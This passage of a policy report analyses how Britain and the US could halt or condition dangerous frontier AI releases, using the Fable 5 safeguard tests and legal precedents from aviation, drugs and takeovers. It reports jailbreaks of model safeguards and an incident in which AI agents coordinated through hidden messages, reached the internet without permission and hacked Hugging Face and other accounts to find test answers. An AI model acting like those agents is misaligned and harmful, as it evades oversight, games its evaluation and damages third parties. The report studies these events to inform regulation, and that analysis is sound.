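Every job got done in April, mainly because the developer and the institute agreed that the model was dangerous. AISI had tested the model beforehand and may have influenced Anthropic in private, but Anthropic announced the restriction before AISI published its findings. The case shows that an institute can warn people quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether an institute's findings can hold back a developer that wants to launch.

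Anthropic had also set the condition for a wider release and would itself decide when it had met that condition. Two months later it launched Fable 5, and wrote in its launch post that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

### Fable 5 before its launch

AISI got past some of those safeguards before the launch. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports AISI's account from the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model. AISI tested the final launch version and within a few hours had a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could make the model carry out harmful actions over several steps, but it did not get the model to complete a long attack from start to finish.

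AISI cautioned that its results were interim, came from a "compressed testing window", and relied on methods that its staff had to adapt for longer tasks. It warned against treating the time and effort involved as a measure of the safeguards' strength.

Anthropic concluded from a larger set of tests that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against its earlier model Opus 4.8.

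The two accounts are compatible. AISI had shown that specialists could get some forbidden help, but had not shown that they could get a complete attack. Nobody knew how much further they would have got with more time. Anthropic said it would keep working with AISI on the safeguards, but it launched the model before anyone found out. A developer that controls both the length of the test and the launch date can always launch before such a question is answered, without hiding or disputing the testers' findings.

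A week after the launch, a peer in the House of Lords cited AISI's findings and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The peer said the flaws could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. According to SC Media, AISI's statement in the system card was about hacking, so the peer either knew of another finding or had misunderstood this one.

According to the transcript in Westminster Brief, the minister replied that AISI had tested both models and that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators. The minister added that basic security measures generally make such models less effective at attacking. That is sensible advice for a hospital or a bank, but the question was who could stop the launch, and the minister only addressed warning people. The minister did not commit to a new power or say whether anyone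 in government had asked Anthropic to wait.

Another peer asked whether ministers had pressed Anthropic about the separate jailbreak that had led to the American export order four days earlier. The minister replied that AISI gives developers feedback and publishes its findings. Yet AISI's list of publications up to late October includes no standalone report on Fable 5's safeguards. People outside government could learn AISI's view of those safeguards only from the document in which Anthropic made its case for the launch.

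### The OpenAI agents, July 2026

In July, an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack itself created a danger when the models' agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the test's answers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026).

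| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents knock out an internal service | OpenAI's security staff, who do not grasp what the messages mean |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which contains the attack and calls the FBI |
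| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |
| 23 July | An official says that the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has been briefed | The White House, perhaps earlier |

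The only source for the call to the FBI is an unnamed person who told Reuters that Hugging Face made it before hearing from OpenAI. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the article without identifying any, but the chronology it published a month later supports the main point. OpenAI (2026) had first said that its security team discovered the activity internally, which was true, but the team did so three days after the victim had publicly announced the attack.

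The worst failure of reporting happened inside OpenAI. A team saw the unauthorised messages and internet access about seven weeks before the alert on 19 July, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand their importance. They rebuilt the damaged service and restarted the cyber tests. A law requiring OpenAI to report what its leaders knew would not have helped much in early July, because its leaders did not know enough.

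Other victims learned even later. On 28 July, an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI said the same day that its models had used four accounts on four services during the incident. It said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly, but announced no deadline for doing so.

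OpenAI told the European Commission about the incident before it told the public. In California, officials concluded that the law did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the incident fit poorly even in the closest reportable category, deception that points to a higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the agents had deceived anyone was debatable, and the link from stolen test answers to mass casualties was weak. They also point out that a company often can't judge these things until it has investigated, so the duty to report depends on the findings of an investigation that the report itself might have started.

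After a later episode, OpenAI said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS. That description is fair, but it is also convenient for a company deciding what to disclose.

No one outside OpenAI has fully examined who was at fault. A committee of its board oversaw the company's review. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the models had behaved, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excludes both the signs in late May and the week in which OpenAI had not yet recognised its own agents. Mission Local reported that the groups also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An investigation by California's attorney general may eventually fill some of this gap.

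In Britain, the Commons science committee took the matter up on 4 September. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, put four questions to Narayan in a letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee:

- What did the incident mean for the UK's AI safety framework?
- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and were they adequate?
- What had the government discussed with developers about models that bypass controls, and how confident was it in their testing before release?
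- Were voluntary commitments still sufficient, or was the government considering statutory requirements?

Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and promised to publish it, but none appears to be public. The second question is the most telling, because the chair of the responsible committee was still asking what the reporting rules were more than six weeks after the disclosure.

### Which American body is in charge

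Few people in the UK receive a dangerous finding, and none of them can forbid a launch. Several bodies have a claim to act in the US, and their claims overlap.

| Body | Its part so far | What it can order | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Nothing | Whom it must tell about a dangerous result, and how soon |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its director decides which models count as "covered"; it checked Amazon's finding about Fable | Nothing under the June executive order | What follows from its findings, and who handles dangers other than hacking |
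| National Cyber Director | Leads cyber policy in the White House; reportedly asked companies to keep models from AISI | No order made public | What authority lies behind such a request |
| Commerce Department | Stopped the supply of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export licences, with penalties | Whether remote use of a model is an export |
| Super Intelligence Force | Meets the companies that signed the September accord | No power made public | Whether it can settle disagreements between the others |

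The Fable order involved the Treasury, the NSA, the White House and Commerce, and the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that assessment was CAISI's job. Each office had acted defensibly, but Congress could not find one that would take responsibility for both the finding and the decision.

Approval can be equally unclear. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, but Commerce stopped it three days after launch. In late July, Axios reported that OpenAI was pushing for government approval to release its most powerful model, although no law required it. A company in that position cannot know which office's approval is final, and it cannot appeal if no office has formally refused.

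The new arrangements have not fixed this. The August framework reportedly puts no single agency in charge of a review. Before the June order, Anthropic had dealt for weeks with two White House offices, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies. The company now promises to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks. With no recipient named, the developer chooses whom to tell first. That may matter, because the Treasury and CAISI would probably react differently to the same finding.

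Members of Congress don't agree on who should be in charge either. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, one bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security shut down models that had escaped control, while another would have had the Commerce Department accredit security auditors. Senator Mark Warner wanted developers to submit their models to the NSA, as Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported.

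State officials may hold information that federal officials need. California requires large developers to send its emergency office, Cal OES, summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Some state laws limit officials' ability to share such summaries, which Arnold and Llerena find odd because federal agencies will take the lead if a model threatens national security.

### Whether the testers should also decide

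The simplest solution would be to let the institute that finds a danger decide what happens next. Its staff understand the result better than anyone they might hand it to. AISI's finding on Fable came with several caveats, but these were missing when it was described in the House of Lords a week later. Officials who received Amazon's report in June described a cyber weapon, while many security specialists saw routine defensive work. Letting the testers decide would avoid this kind of distortion.

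If AISI's testers could block a launch, companies would probably be less candid with them. A company that gives AISI deep access now, as OpenAI did in 2025, gets free expert help and risks little, because it still decides whether to launch. If the testers could overrule that decision, the company's lawyers would want to check every document before sharing it. Even a statute that compelled the company to hand over a model could hardly make an engineer mention that one of the filters seems a bit weak.

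This argument has limits. Candour is less useful if the developer can ignore what testers find with its help. AISI also did not get access to Mythos 5.1, even though it has no legal powers. And a voluntary institute has a reason to be lenient, because it depends on the developer for access to the next model. Legal powers would remove that particular pressure.

If a finding of serious danger automatically meant a ban, companies, ministers and foreign governments would all have a stake in how the testers worded it. Testers who knew that a harsh result would cost a company billions might start looking for a milder one, or a cautious team might look for a harsher one. When somebody else decides what to do about a finding, the testers can report an awkward result without weighing its consequences.

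The consequences also go beyond the testers' expertise. An expert in biological weapons can judge how much a model would help an attacker. But somebody answerable to voters should decide whether that outweighs what hospitals, researchers and cyber defenders would lose without the model, because that is a political judgement.

Splitting the roles need not cause a long delay. American officials went from a phone call to a shutdown in about a day, using another company's tests. The greater risk is that each body blames the other. An institute can be blamed even for decisions it had no power to make. On 20 May, according to Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

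Combining the roles creates a different accountability problem, because nobody independent would check the tests, which can themselves go wrong. Over four days in July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests, and in ten of them agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, eWeek reported. AISI referred the matter to the NCSC and to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, according to Eastern Eye. If AISI had also licensed models, it would have been deciding whether developers were careful enough while its own care was in question.

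On balance, a body separate from the testers should decide how to act on a dangerous finding, as the Commons business committee also recommended, but only if the handover works. The institute should have to send the finding, in writing and with its caveats, to one named official, who should have to reply with reasons by a fixed date. Without those two duties, separation produces roughly what Britain and the United States have now, where testers can report a danger and everyone else can deny responsibility for acting on it. The case for letting testers act alone is strongest when they find a danger hours before a launch, but even then they would need only the authority to delay the launch until the official replies.

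### Day 12 of a 30-day test

Suppose an American developer gives an institute a closed model for 30 days and plans to launch it when the test ends. On day 12 the testers find that, without its safeguards, the model gives serious help with making a biological weapon. The developer disagrees, arguing that a trained biologist could find most of the material elsewhere and that its filters will block the rest.

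Both objections can be tested, and 18 days remain. AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for closer manual work, which would fit. Full expert red teaming takes several weeks and might not finish in time, and a proper comparison between people with and without the model would almost certainly take too long. The developer could extend the test but has no duty to do so.

**In the United States**, CAISI would tell the developer and presumably its own superiors in the Commerce Department. It is unclear who would act next. The NSA's threshold covers only hacking, so a biological finding would not make this a "covered" model, and the August framework names no lead agency for such a case. The June order caps the access a developer can offer at 30 days, but the developer could also end the test by withdrawing its model on day 13 and launch early.

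Officials would most likely first call the company and ask it to delay the launch or limit access to vetted users. OpenAI reportedly accepted such a request for GPT-5.6, and most companies probably would after what happened to Anthropic. If the company refused, Commerce could send an export control letter within a day or so. The letter would rely on the same disputed legal theory as the one used in June. It would not prevent the company from launching the model to verified Americans only, and the person the testers were worried about might be one of them.

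State law would add little, because the finding would not count as a reportable incident.

**In Britain**, AISI would tell the developer and the government. A minister could call the company's chief executive but could not forbid the launch. The NCSC, which handled the warnings about Mythos and Fable, deals with cyberattacks. In June, ministers gave Parliament no indication of who would handle a biological danger.

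Ministers could also ask the US government to act. AISI and CAISI already work together, and published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But if Commerce responded with an order like the one in June, it would bar foreign nationals, including AISI's British staff, from accessing the model. Britain's most effective way to stop the launch could therefore also stop AISI from testing the model when Britain needed a second result.

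AISI could instead threaten to publish its finding. Publishing the details would help anyone who wanted to build the weapon, while a vague statement would let the developer say it had considered the concern and disagreed. Either way, the company might not give AISI its next model. Parliament could not easily apply pressure before the launch, because ministers do not normally reveal which models AISI is testing.

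Warning the public about a pathogen would be difficult in both countries, because people have no equivalent of the patch a company can apply to a software flaw. The warning would be more useful to health agencies and to firms that sell synthetic DNA, which can check suspicious orders. No published rule in either country requires the institute or the developer to warn them.

The developer could launch on day 30 if nobody had persuaded it not to. In the European Union, launching with inadequate safeguards would break the law, but the Commission would have to learn of the finding before it could act. In Britain and the United States, the institute would have a record of its warning and the developer would have a record of its reply, but neither would have to disclose its record until a court or a committee asked for it.

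## The powers needed to halt a release or attach conditions

To stop a dangerous launch, officials need the power to forbid it, advance notice that it is coming, access to the model in a form they can test, and time to check a first result. Legislatures have created powers of this kind for aircraft, drug trials and company takeovers, but no country has all of them for AI.

The table lists those powers, adapted to frontier models, from weakest to strongest. It assumes that a testing institute reports what it finds and a separate regulator acts on it. The notice period comes from American rules on drug trials, and the fines come from British takeover law. The six-month limit is based on a guess about how long evidence about a model stays reliable.

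| Power | Trigger and evidence | Who uses it | How long it lasts | Maximum fine | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | A company is training or running a frontier model; no suspicion needed | Institute or regulator | Until the deadline in each request | 0.1% of worldwide turnover a day | Officials learn of dangers from the press |
| Require notice | A planned release; no suspicion needed | Regulator | 30 days before release | 5% of worldwide turnover | Testing starts after launch |
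| Compel access | A notice, or a reason to retest | Institute | The notice period, or a set time for a retest | 0.1% a day | Developers choose which models get tested |
| Impose a standstill | One written finding that gives reasonable grounds to suspect serious danger | Institute for 72 hours, then regulator | 30 days, renewable once | 5% | The developer launches before a second test |
| Attach conditions | Serious danger is more likely than not, and conditions would contain it | Regulator | Until the developer fixes the problem, with a review every six months | 5%, plus 0.1% a day | Officials must choose between a ban and nothing |
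| Forbid release | The same evidence, but no condition would be enough | Regulator | Six months, renewable on fresh evidence | 5%, plus 0.1% a day | A determined developer launches anyway |
| Order a recall | Suspicion for a 30-day suspension; danger more likely than not for anything longer | Regulator | 30 days, then six months at a time | 5%, plus 0.1% a day | A flaw found after launch stays in use |
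| Restrict internal use | Evidence that a model evades control or that the company cannot contain it | Regulator | 30 days, then six months at a time | 5%, plus 0.1% a day | A dangerous test carries on |

### Information, notice and access

Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers examine, freeze and block takeovers that threaten national security. A company that breaks an order can owe 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and up to 0.1% of turnover for each further day. A company that withholds information owes at most £30,000, plus £15,000 a day. That may be enough for a takeover, because a buyer who wants the minister's decision has a reason to cooperate. A developer that would prefer no decision could pay £15,000 a day indefinitely, so the fine in the table is much higher. The Act's criminal penalties would deter executives better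 than its fines, because people who withhold information or knowingly give false answers can go to prison for up to two years.

A duty to give notice depends on what counts as a release. The definition should cover supplying a model to a few selected partners, as with Mythos, and publishing its weights. It should also cover updates that add a dangerous ability or weaken the safeguards, but not every update, because a developer would then have to wait 30 days to install a better filter.

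American aviation law is a good model for access because it lets the regulator choose the tests. The United States Code's section on *Type certificates* (2019) requires the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to carry out whatever tests they consider necessary for safety, or make the manufacturer do so. A similar clause for AI would let the institute demand a version of a model without safeguards, and the staff and computing power to test it properly.

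The rest of aircraft certification is a poor model for AI. The FAA certifies a design if it meets minimum standards that engineers have developed over decades. Nobody has comparable standards for AI, so a regulator that had to certify each model as safe would either refuse them all or issue certificates that meant little. The scheme in the table instead allows a developer to launch after 30 days unless the regulator objects.

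### Halting a launch on incomplete evidence

American drug trials already work this way. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency objects, according to Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*. The FDA can also order a "clinical hold", which delays a trial or suspends one that has started.

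FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold, which include an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to the people in the trial and too little information from the company to judge the risk. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, officials first try to settle the problem by discussion, which works in most cases, according to FDA guidance. They can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, officials have 30 days to respond.

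The comparison with drug trials fails in two ways. A drug trial mainly endangers its participants, who are few, are known to the doctors and have agreed to take part. A model can help one user harm thousands of people who have never heard of it, which is a reason for a stronger power. The "too little information" ground would also be risky for AI, because tests are so immature that officials could always say they needed more data, and a hold might never end. That ground should apply only when a developer has failed to supply something specific that the regulator asked for.

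British takeover law handles the step from suspicion to proof better. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a minister can "call in" a deal on a reasonable suspicion that it may create a risk to national security. Under Part 2 of the Act (*Remedies*), the minister then has 30 working days to assess the deal, and 45 more if needed. During that time, the minister can freeze the deal with an interim order if this is necessary and proportionate to stop the parties from acting before the decision. To block the deal or attach conditions, the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that the risk exists, and that the order is necessary and proportionate.

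This fits the earlier example of repeated tests, which used invented error rates. One warning meant a 32% chance that the model was dangerous, enough for a suspicion, and a second independent warning raised it to 81%. A legislature could reasonably accept less certainty where the harm might be a pandemic.

The Act itself would not work for halting a release or attaching conditions, however. It applies when somebody gains control of a company or an asset. Software and algorithms count as assets, so a business that licenses a model might conceivably be covered, but officials would have to treat each customer as a separate acquisition, and the Act mostly exempts people buying for private use. The process is also too slow, because the two assessment periods add up to 15 weeks, longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November.

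### Conditions, bans and recalls

A regulator that can only ban a model will hesitate over a moderate danger or overreact to it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, restricted access and better logging when a model gives moderate help with misuse, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) proposes that officials tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence and escalate only if the developer doesn't fix it within a set time. Either approach might have spared Fable 5's users the shutdown in June.

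The FAA uses airworthiness directives to deal with faults in aircraft already in service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* requires the FAA to find that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Anyone who flies an affected aircraft without complying breaks the law on every flight. An operator can propose a different fix if it is safe enough. AI developers should have the same option, since they usually know more than officials about how to repair their models.

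In November 2025 the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, ordered an urgent fix to the Airbus A320 family after one aircraft briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. EASA traced the weakness to a software update. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, the order covered around 6,000 aircraft, and the software fix essentially undid the update, which took a few hours at most. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) put the labour cost at $255 for each of about 550 American aircraft that might need work. A recall can therefore be cheap if a safe earlier version exists. A law could require AI developers to keep the previous model ready to run for some months after a launch.

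Regulators sometimes have to act before they understand a fault. In 2025, an engine came off an MD-11 cargo plane during takeoff. Four days later the FAA grounded the type, while the cause was still under investigation. Its directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, called this an interim action and required an inspection before any plane flew again.

An AI regulator would rarely have evidence as clear as an engine missing from an aircraft. An unsafe aircraft is usually malfunctioning, but a model that writes code for cyberattacks may be working as its developer intended, and defenders may want that ability. The legal test for a recall therefore has to weigh the harm and the good that users can do with the model, not only whether it has a defect.

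Fines need to be large enough that defying an order would cost a developer more than it gained. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the rates in Britain's takeover law would mean a fine of up to $1 billion, then up to $20 million a day. Even that might not stop a company that expected to earn more from launching. The British Act also allows prison sentences of up to five years for breaking an order and lets the government ask a court for an injunction, and an AI law would need both powers.

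### Restricting internal use

The power to restrict internal use is the most intrusive, because it lets officials interrupt a company's own research. It is also the only power in the table that could have stopped OpenAI's cyber tests in July 2026, when the model causing harm was still being tested.

Drug law offers the closest precedent, since a clinical hold stops an experiment before there is a product to sell. Patients already in a suspended trial normally stop taking the drug, but the FDA can let them continue if stopping would endanger them. An order restricting an AI model should be similarly selective, because a complete ban could prevent the people who understand the problem from fixing it. The order could cut the model off from the internet, limit how long it runs unsupervised or bar it from training other models, while letting safety staff keep studying it.

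The trigger for using these powers should be narrow, such as a model that has evaded its controls or weights that the company can't protect from theft. A high score on a hacking test would be a poor trigger by itself, because developers have to build and study models that can hack to learn how to defend against them. The same rules should apply to government testers, because agents in AISI's own tests acted against real people.

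### Limits on the powers

Officials with powers this strong could ruin a company by mistake or punish one they dislike. Rozenshtein noted that, days before the June order, Dario Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Officials can respect such protections without losing much time.

An order restricting an AI model should include written reasons and the conditions for lifting it. A US statute, reproduced by Casemine, requires aviation orders to include the findings of fact behind them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that nobody knew what had made the restricted models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The FDA avoids this by listing the problems a company has to fix.

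The British takeover Act lets ministers remove from an order anything that would harm national security if disclosed. A similar rule for AI could leave a developer trying to repair a flaw without knowing the details. The regulator should have to give the technical details to a few of the developer's engineers with security clearance. If even that is too risky, a court can appoint a cleared lawyer to challenge the secret evidence on the company's behalf, as British courts do in some security cases, but the lawyer couldn't help repair the flaw.

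**Independence.** In the British system, a minister decides. At the FDA, division directors, who rank well below the political leadership, can impose and lift holds on drug trials (FDA 2018). An AI ban involves bigger political choices than most drug trials, so the legislature should set the test and the regulator should apply it. If a minister can overrule the regulator, the minister should have to publish a direction with reasons, so that neither side can rely on a private request.

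**Fast appeal.** When the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency, and a separate board must rule within five days, according to the statute on FindLaw. The board must decide the full appeal within 60 days and can reject the FAA's version of the facts. But even a quick appeal may offer little protection. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reported that judges reviewing the emergency claim had to assume the FAA's allegations were true. In the procedure's first six months, none of the 24 pilots and other licence holders who used it got an order put on hold. An AI tribunal would need its own technical advisers and the freedom to question the test result. Britain's takeover law would be a weaker model because it lets companies challenge whether a decision was lawful but gives them no full review of its merits, as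 Ashurst's *Quickguide UK national security and investment control regime* explains.

Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review and a written decision within 30 days, with orders lapsing if officials miss the deadline. This prevents a temporary order from becoming permanent because officials fail to act, but a developer could make an order lapse by answering questions slowly. British takeover law pauses the deadline while an information request is outstanding, and an AI law should do the same.

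A regulator that acts against one model should have to test its close competitors within a few weeks, then extend the order or explain why not. AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* reported that the FAA, within a week of grounding the MD-11, extended the order to the MD-10 and several versions of the DC-10, which have a similar engine mounting. After the Fable order, by contrast, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Maldonado would go further and require proof, before any order, that the ability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models. That is a sensible way to prevent pointless orders, but as a fixed rule it would stop the regulator from acting whenever one model with the same dangerous ability was already available.

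### Free speech objections in the United States

American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a government order that blocks publication in advance. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The opinion is therefore not binding, though it is still a warning to legislators.

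Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard a restriction on publishing an open model, or on access to one hosted on a company's servers, as a prior restraint. The government's best reply is that it is regulating what software does, as it does with other dangerous tools. This argument is fairly convincing when the trigger for a restriction is help with a biological weapon, but it would be much less convincing for a trigger such as "harmful influence", which officials could use against lawful opinions.

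The Supreme Court has allowed some advance screening under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, it required the censor to prove its case, block a film only briefly before a court ruling, and get a prompt decision from a judge. An indefinite hold would not meet those conditions, but a 30-day standstill with a five-day appeal has a reasonable chance of doing so if the appeal leads quickly to a court.

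The objection is strongest for open weights. Export rules exempt some widely available software, and sanctions law exempts "informational materials", partly to protect free access to information, according to Harvard Law Review. Publishing weights may therefore have better legal protection than running a closed service, even though officials can't undo publication.

### Open weights, cloud copies and essential services

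For open-weight models, nearly all the useful powers apply before publication. The regulator should assess the model with its safeguards removed and be more willing to extend a standstill. It could also allow a staged release, in which the developer first runs the model on its own servers and publishes the weights some months later if no serious problem appears. A foreign developer with no business in the country could ignore these requirements, though the regulator could make large-scale use of its model harder by forbidding local cloud companies to host it.

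Closed models can have several copies too, because developers often sell them through cloud companies that run the models in their own data centres. An order addressed only to the developer might leave those copies running. British takeover orders can bind any person or type of person, so an AI law could cover cloud partners in the same way. The regulator would also need to know who those partners are. An emergency airworthiness directive initially binds only the people who receive it, according to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, and the FAA sends it to all known owners and operators. The release notice for a model should therefore list everyone who holds a copy.

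The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) requires a company to recall or otherwise deal with unused supplies when the FDA permanently ends its drug trial. A regulator could similarly order cloud partners to delete a model, but it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy. Disabling access and auditing the servers would be easier to check.

A recall can itself cause harm if people depend on the model. Maldonado cites British lawmakers who said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Aviation law allows limited exceptions in such cases. Under the A320 order, an airline could get a permit to fly an affected plane to a repair site, without passengers and on no more than three flights. A regulator might similarly give a hospital a few days to finish urgent work with a recalled model, if its use were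 closely logged and the dangerous functions were turned off. If the regulator couldn't separate those functions, it would have to weigh the danger of leaving the model on against the danger of a sudden shutdown.

Hospitals and power companies should also prepare before a recall, by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure and testing it. Smaller organisations may struggle to pay for this. The British takeover Act lets ministers, with the Treasury's consent, give financial help to companies affected by a final order. A similar fund for AI could help essential services switch models, and would make a regulator less reluctant to act.

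### Day 12 again, with the powers in place

Suppose the institute makes the same biological finding about a closed model on day 12 of a 30-day test, and the developer again argues that the material is available elsewhere and that its filters will block the rest. This time the law requires the test, so the developer can't end it by withdrawing the model on day 13.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
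| 12 | The institute sends its written finding, with caveats, to the regulator and the developer |
| 15 | The regulator imposes a 30-day standstill and gives its reasons |
| 17 | The developer's time to request an emergency review runs out |
| 22 | The tribunal rules, if the developer asked on day 17 |
| 30 | The planned launch date passes |
| 45 | The standstill ends unless the regulator has renewed it or made a longer order |

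From day 15, a second team attacks the filters and checks whether other available models give the same help. If the filters hold, or the model adds little to the help already available, the regulator lifts the standstill and the developer launches at most 15 days late. If the filters fail only on certain biological questions, the regulator can allow a public launch with those functions blocked and give vetted laboratories access to the full model. If the testers keep finding new ways to get dangerous help, the regulator can forbid the release for six months, and the developer can apply to launch sooner once it has a fix.

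A study comparing people with and without access to the model might still be unfinished on day 45. The regulator could renew the standstill until day 75, but would then have to decide on the evidence it had. If the developer planned to publish the weights, its argument about filters would not apply. The regulator might then allow a launch on the company's servers but forbid publication of the weights.

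An American order of this kind would apply to every user, unlike the June export letter, which restricted only foreign nationals. A British order modelled on the takeover Act could not bind an American developer that did no business in Britain, so the developer could leave Britain out and launch in the United States on day 30. To prevent that, the British regulator would have to send the finding to its American counterpart early enough for officials there to impose their own standstill.

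## Proposals for giving these powers to a public body

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for a federal law on frontier models. Both would make testing compulsory, but OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would let the developer decide whether to launch a model, while Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out ways for an agency or a court to block a dangerous one.

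Two bipartisan bills in Congress take other approaches. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would rely on licensed private inspectors and give the commerce secretary an emergency power to stop a model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test models.

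| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models; no figures yet | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Over 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties cover only the biggest companies | Over 10²⁶ operations, whatever the company's size |
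| Who tests | CAISI | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer; a licensed private verifier checks the biggest companies | Department of Energy |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, unless an agency or court steps in | The developer, unless the commerce secretary steps in | The developer, once it takes part in testing |
| Can officials block a release? | No | Yes, on four listed grounds | Yes, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Only if the developer refuses to take part |
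| If testing runs late | The developer may release | No deadline, but too little testing time is a ground for action | No test has to finish before release | No rule |
| Penalties | Not specified | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue | Up to $1 million a day per violation, and more for defying an emergency order | At least $1 million a day |
| Appeal | None needed, since CAISI gives no orders | Fast court review, or the agency has to sue first | Orders can be suspended or set aside | None specified |

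None of the four proposals combines a compulsory government test before release with the power to stop a model that does badly. OpenAI's plan and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill include a government test but give officials no power to act on a bad result. Anthropic's plan and the FRONTIER Act provide that power but rely mainly on private evaluators, who don't have to finish testing before a model is released.

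### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, have its director report to a cabinet-level official, and give it faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the version users would get. A later version would need a new evaluation only if it crossed a threshold set in advance.

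CAISI could recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. This would improve on current practice, in which the public may never learn that a testing institute objected. The proposal would be stronger if CAISI could publish its own summary, because a developer has a reason to play down a bad finding.

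The blueprint also calls for legal liability for severe harms and would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. That ban could put commercial pressure on developers to have their models tested. However, it depends on whether a model has been evaluated, and the blueprint does not set a standard the model would have to meet.

Private assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically check the most advanced developers' internal use, security and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. These checks could cover dangers that arise long before a release, such as those in OpenAI's own cyber tests that July.

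Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Khan concluded that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one. Khan argued that publicity and liability may be enough for most dangers but are weakest against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit cannot undo it.

Khan's other main worry is that Congress might override state laws, including California's, before a federal system is ready. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place. But Congress could override those laws with a single sentence of legislation, while CAISI would need years to hire staff and develop tests for dangers such as loss of control. The blueprint does not set a date for compulsory evaluations to begin or name anyone to decide when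 CAISI is ready.

### When testing misses its deadline

Under the blueprint, Congress would set a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

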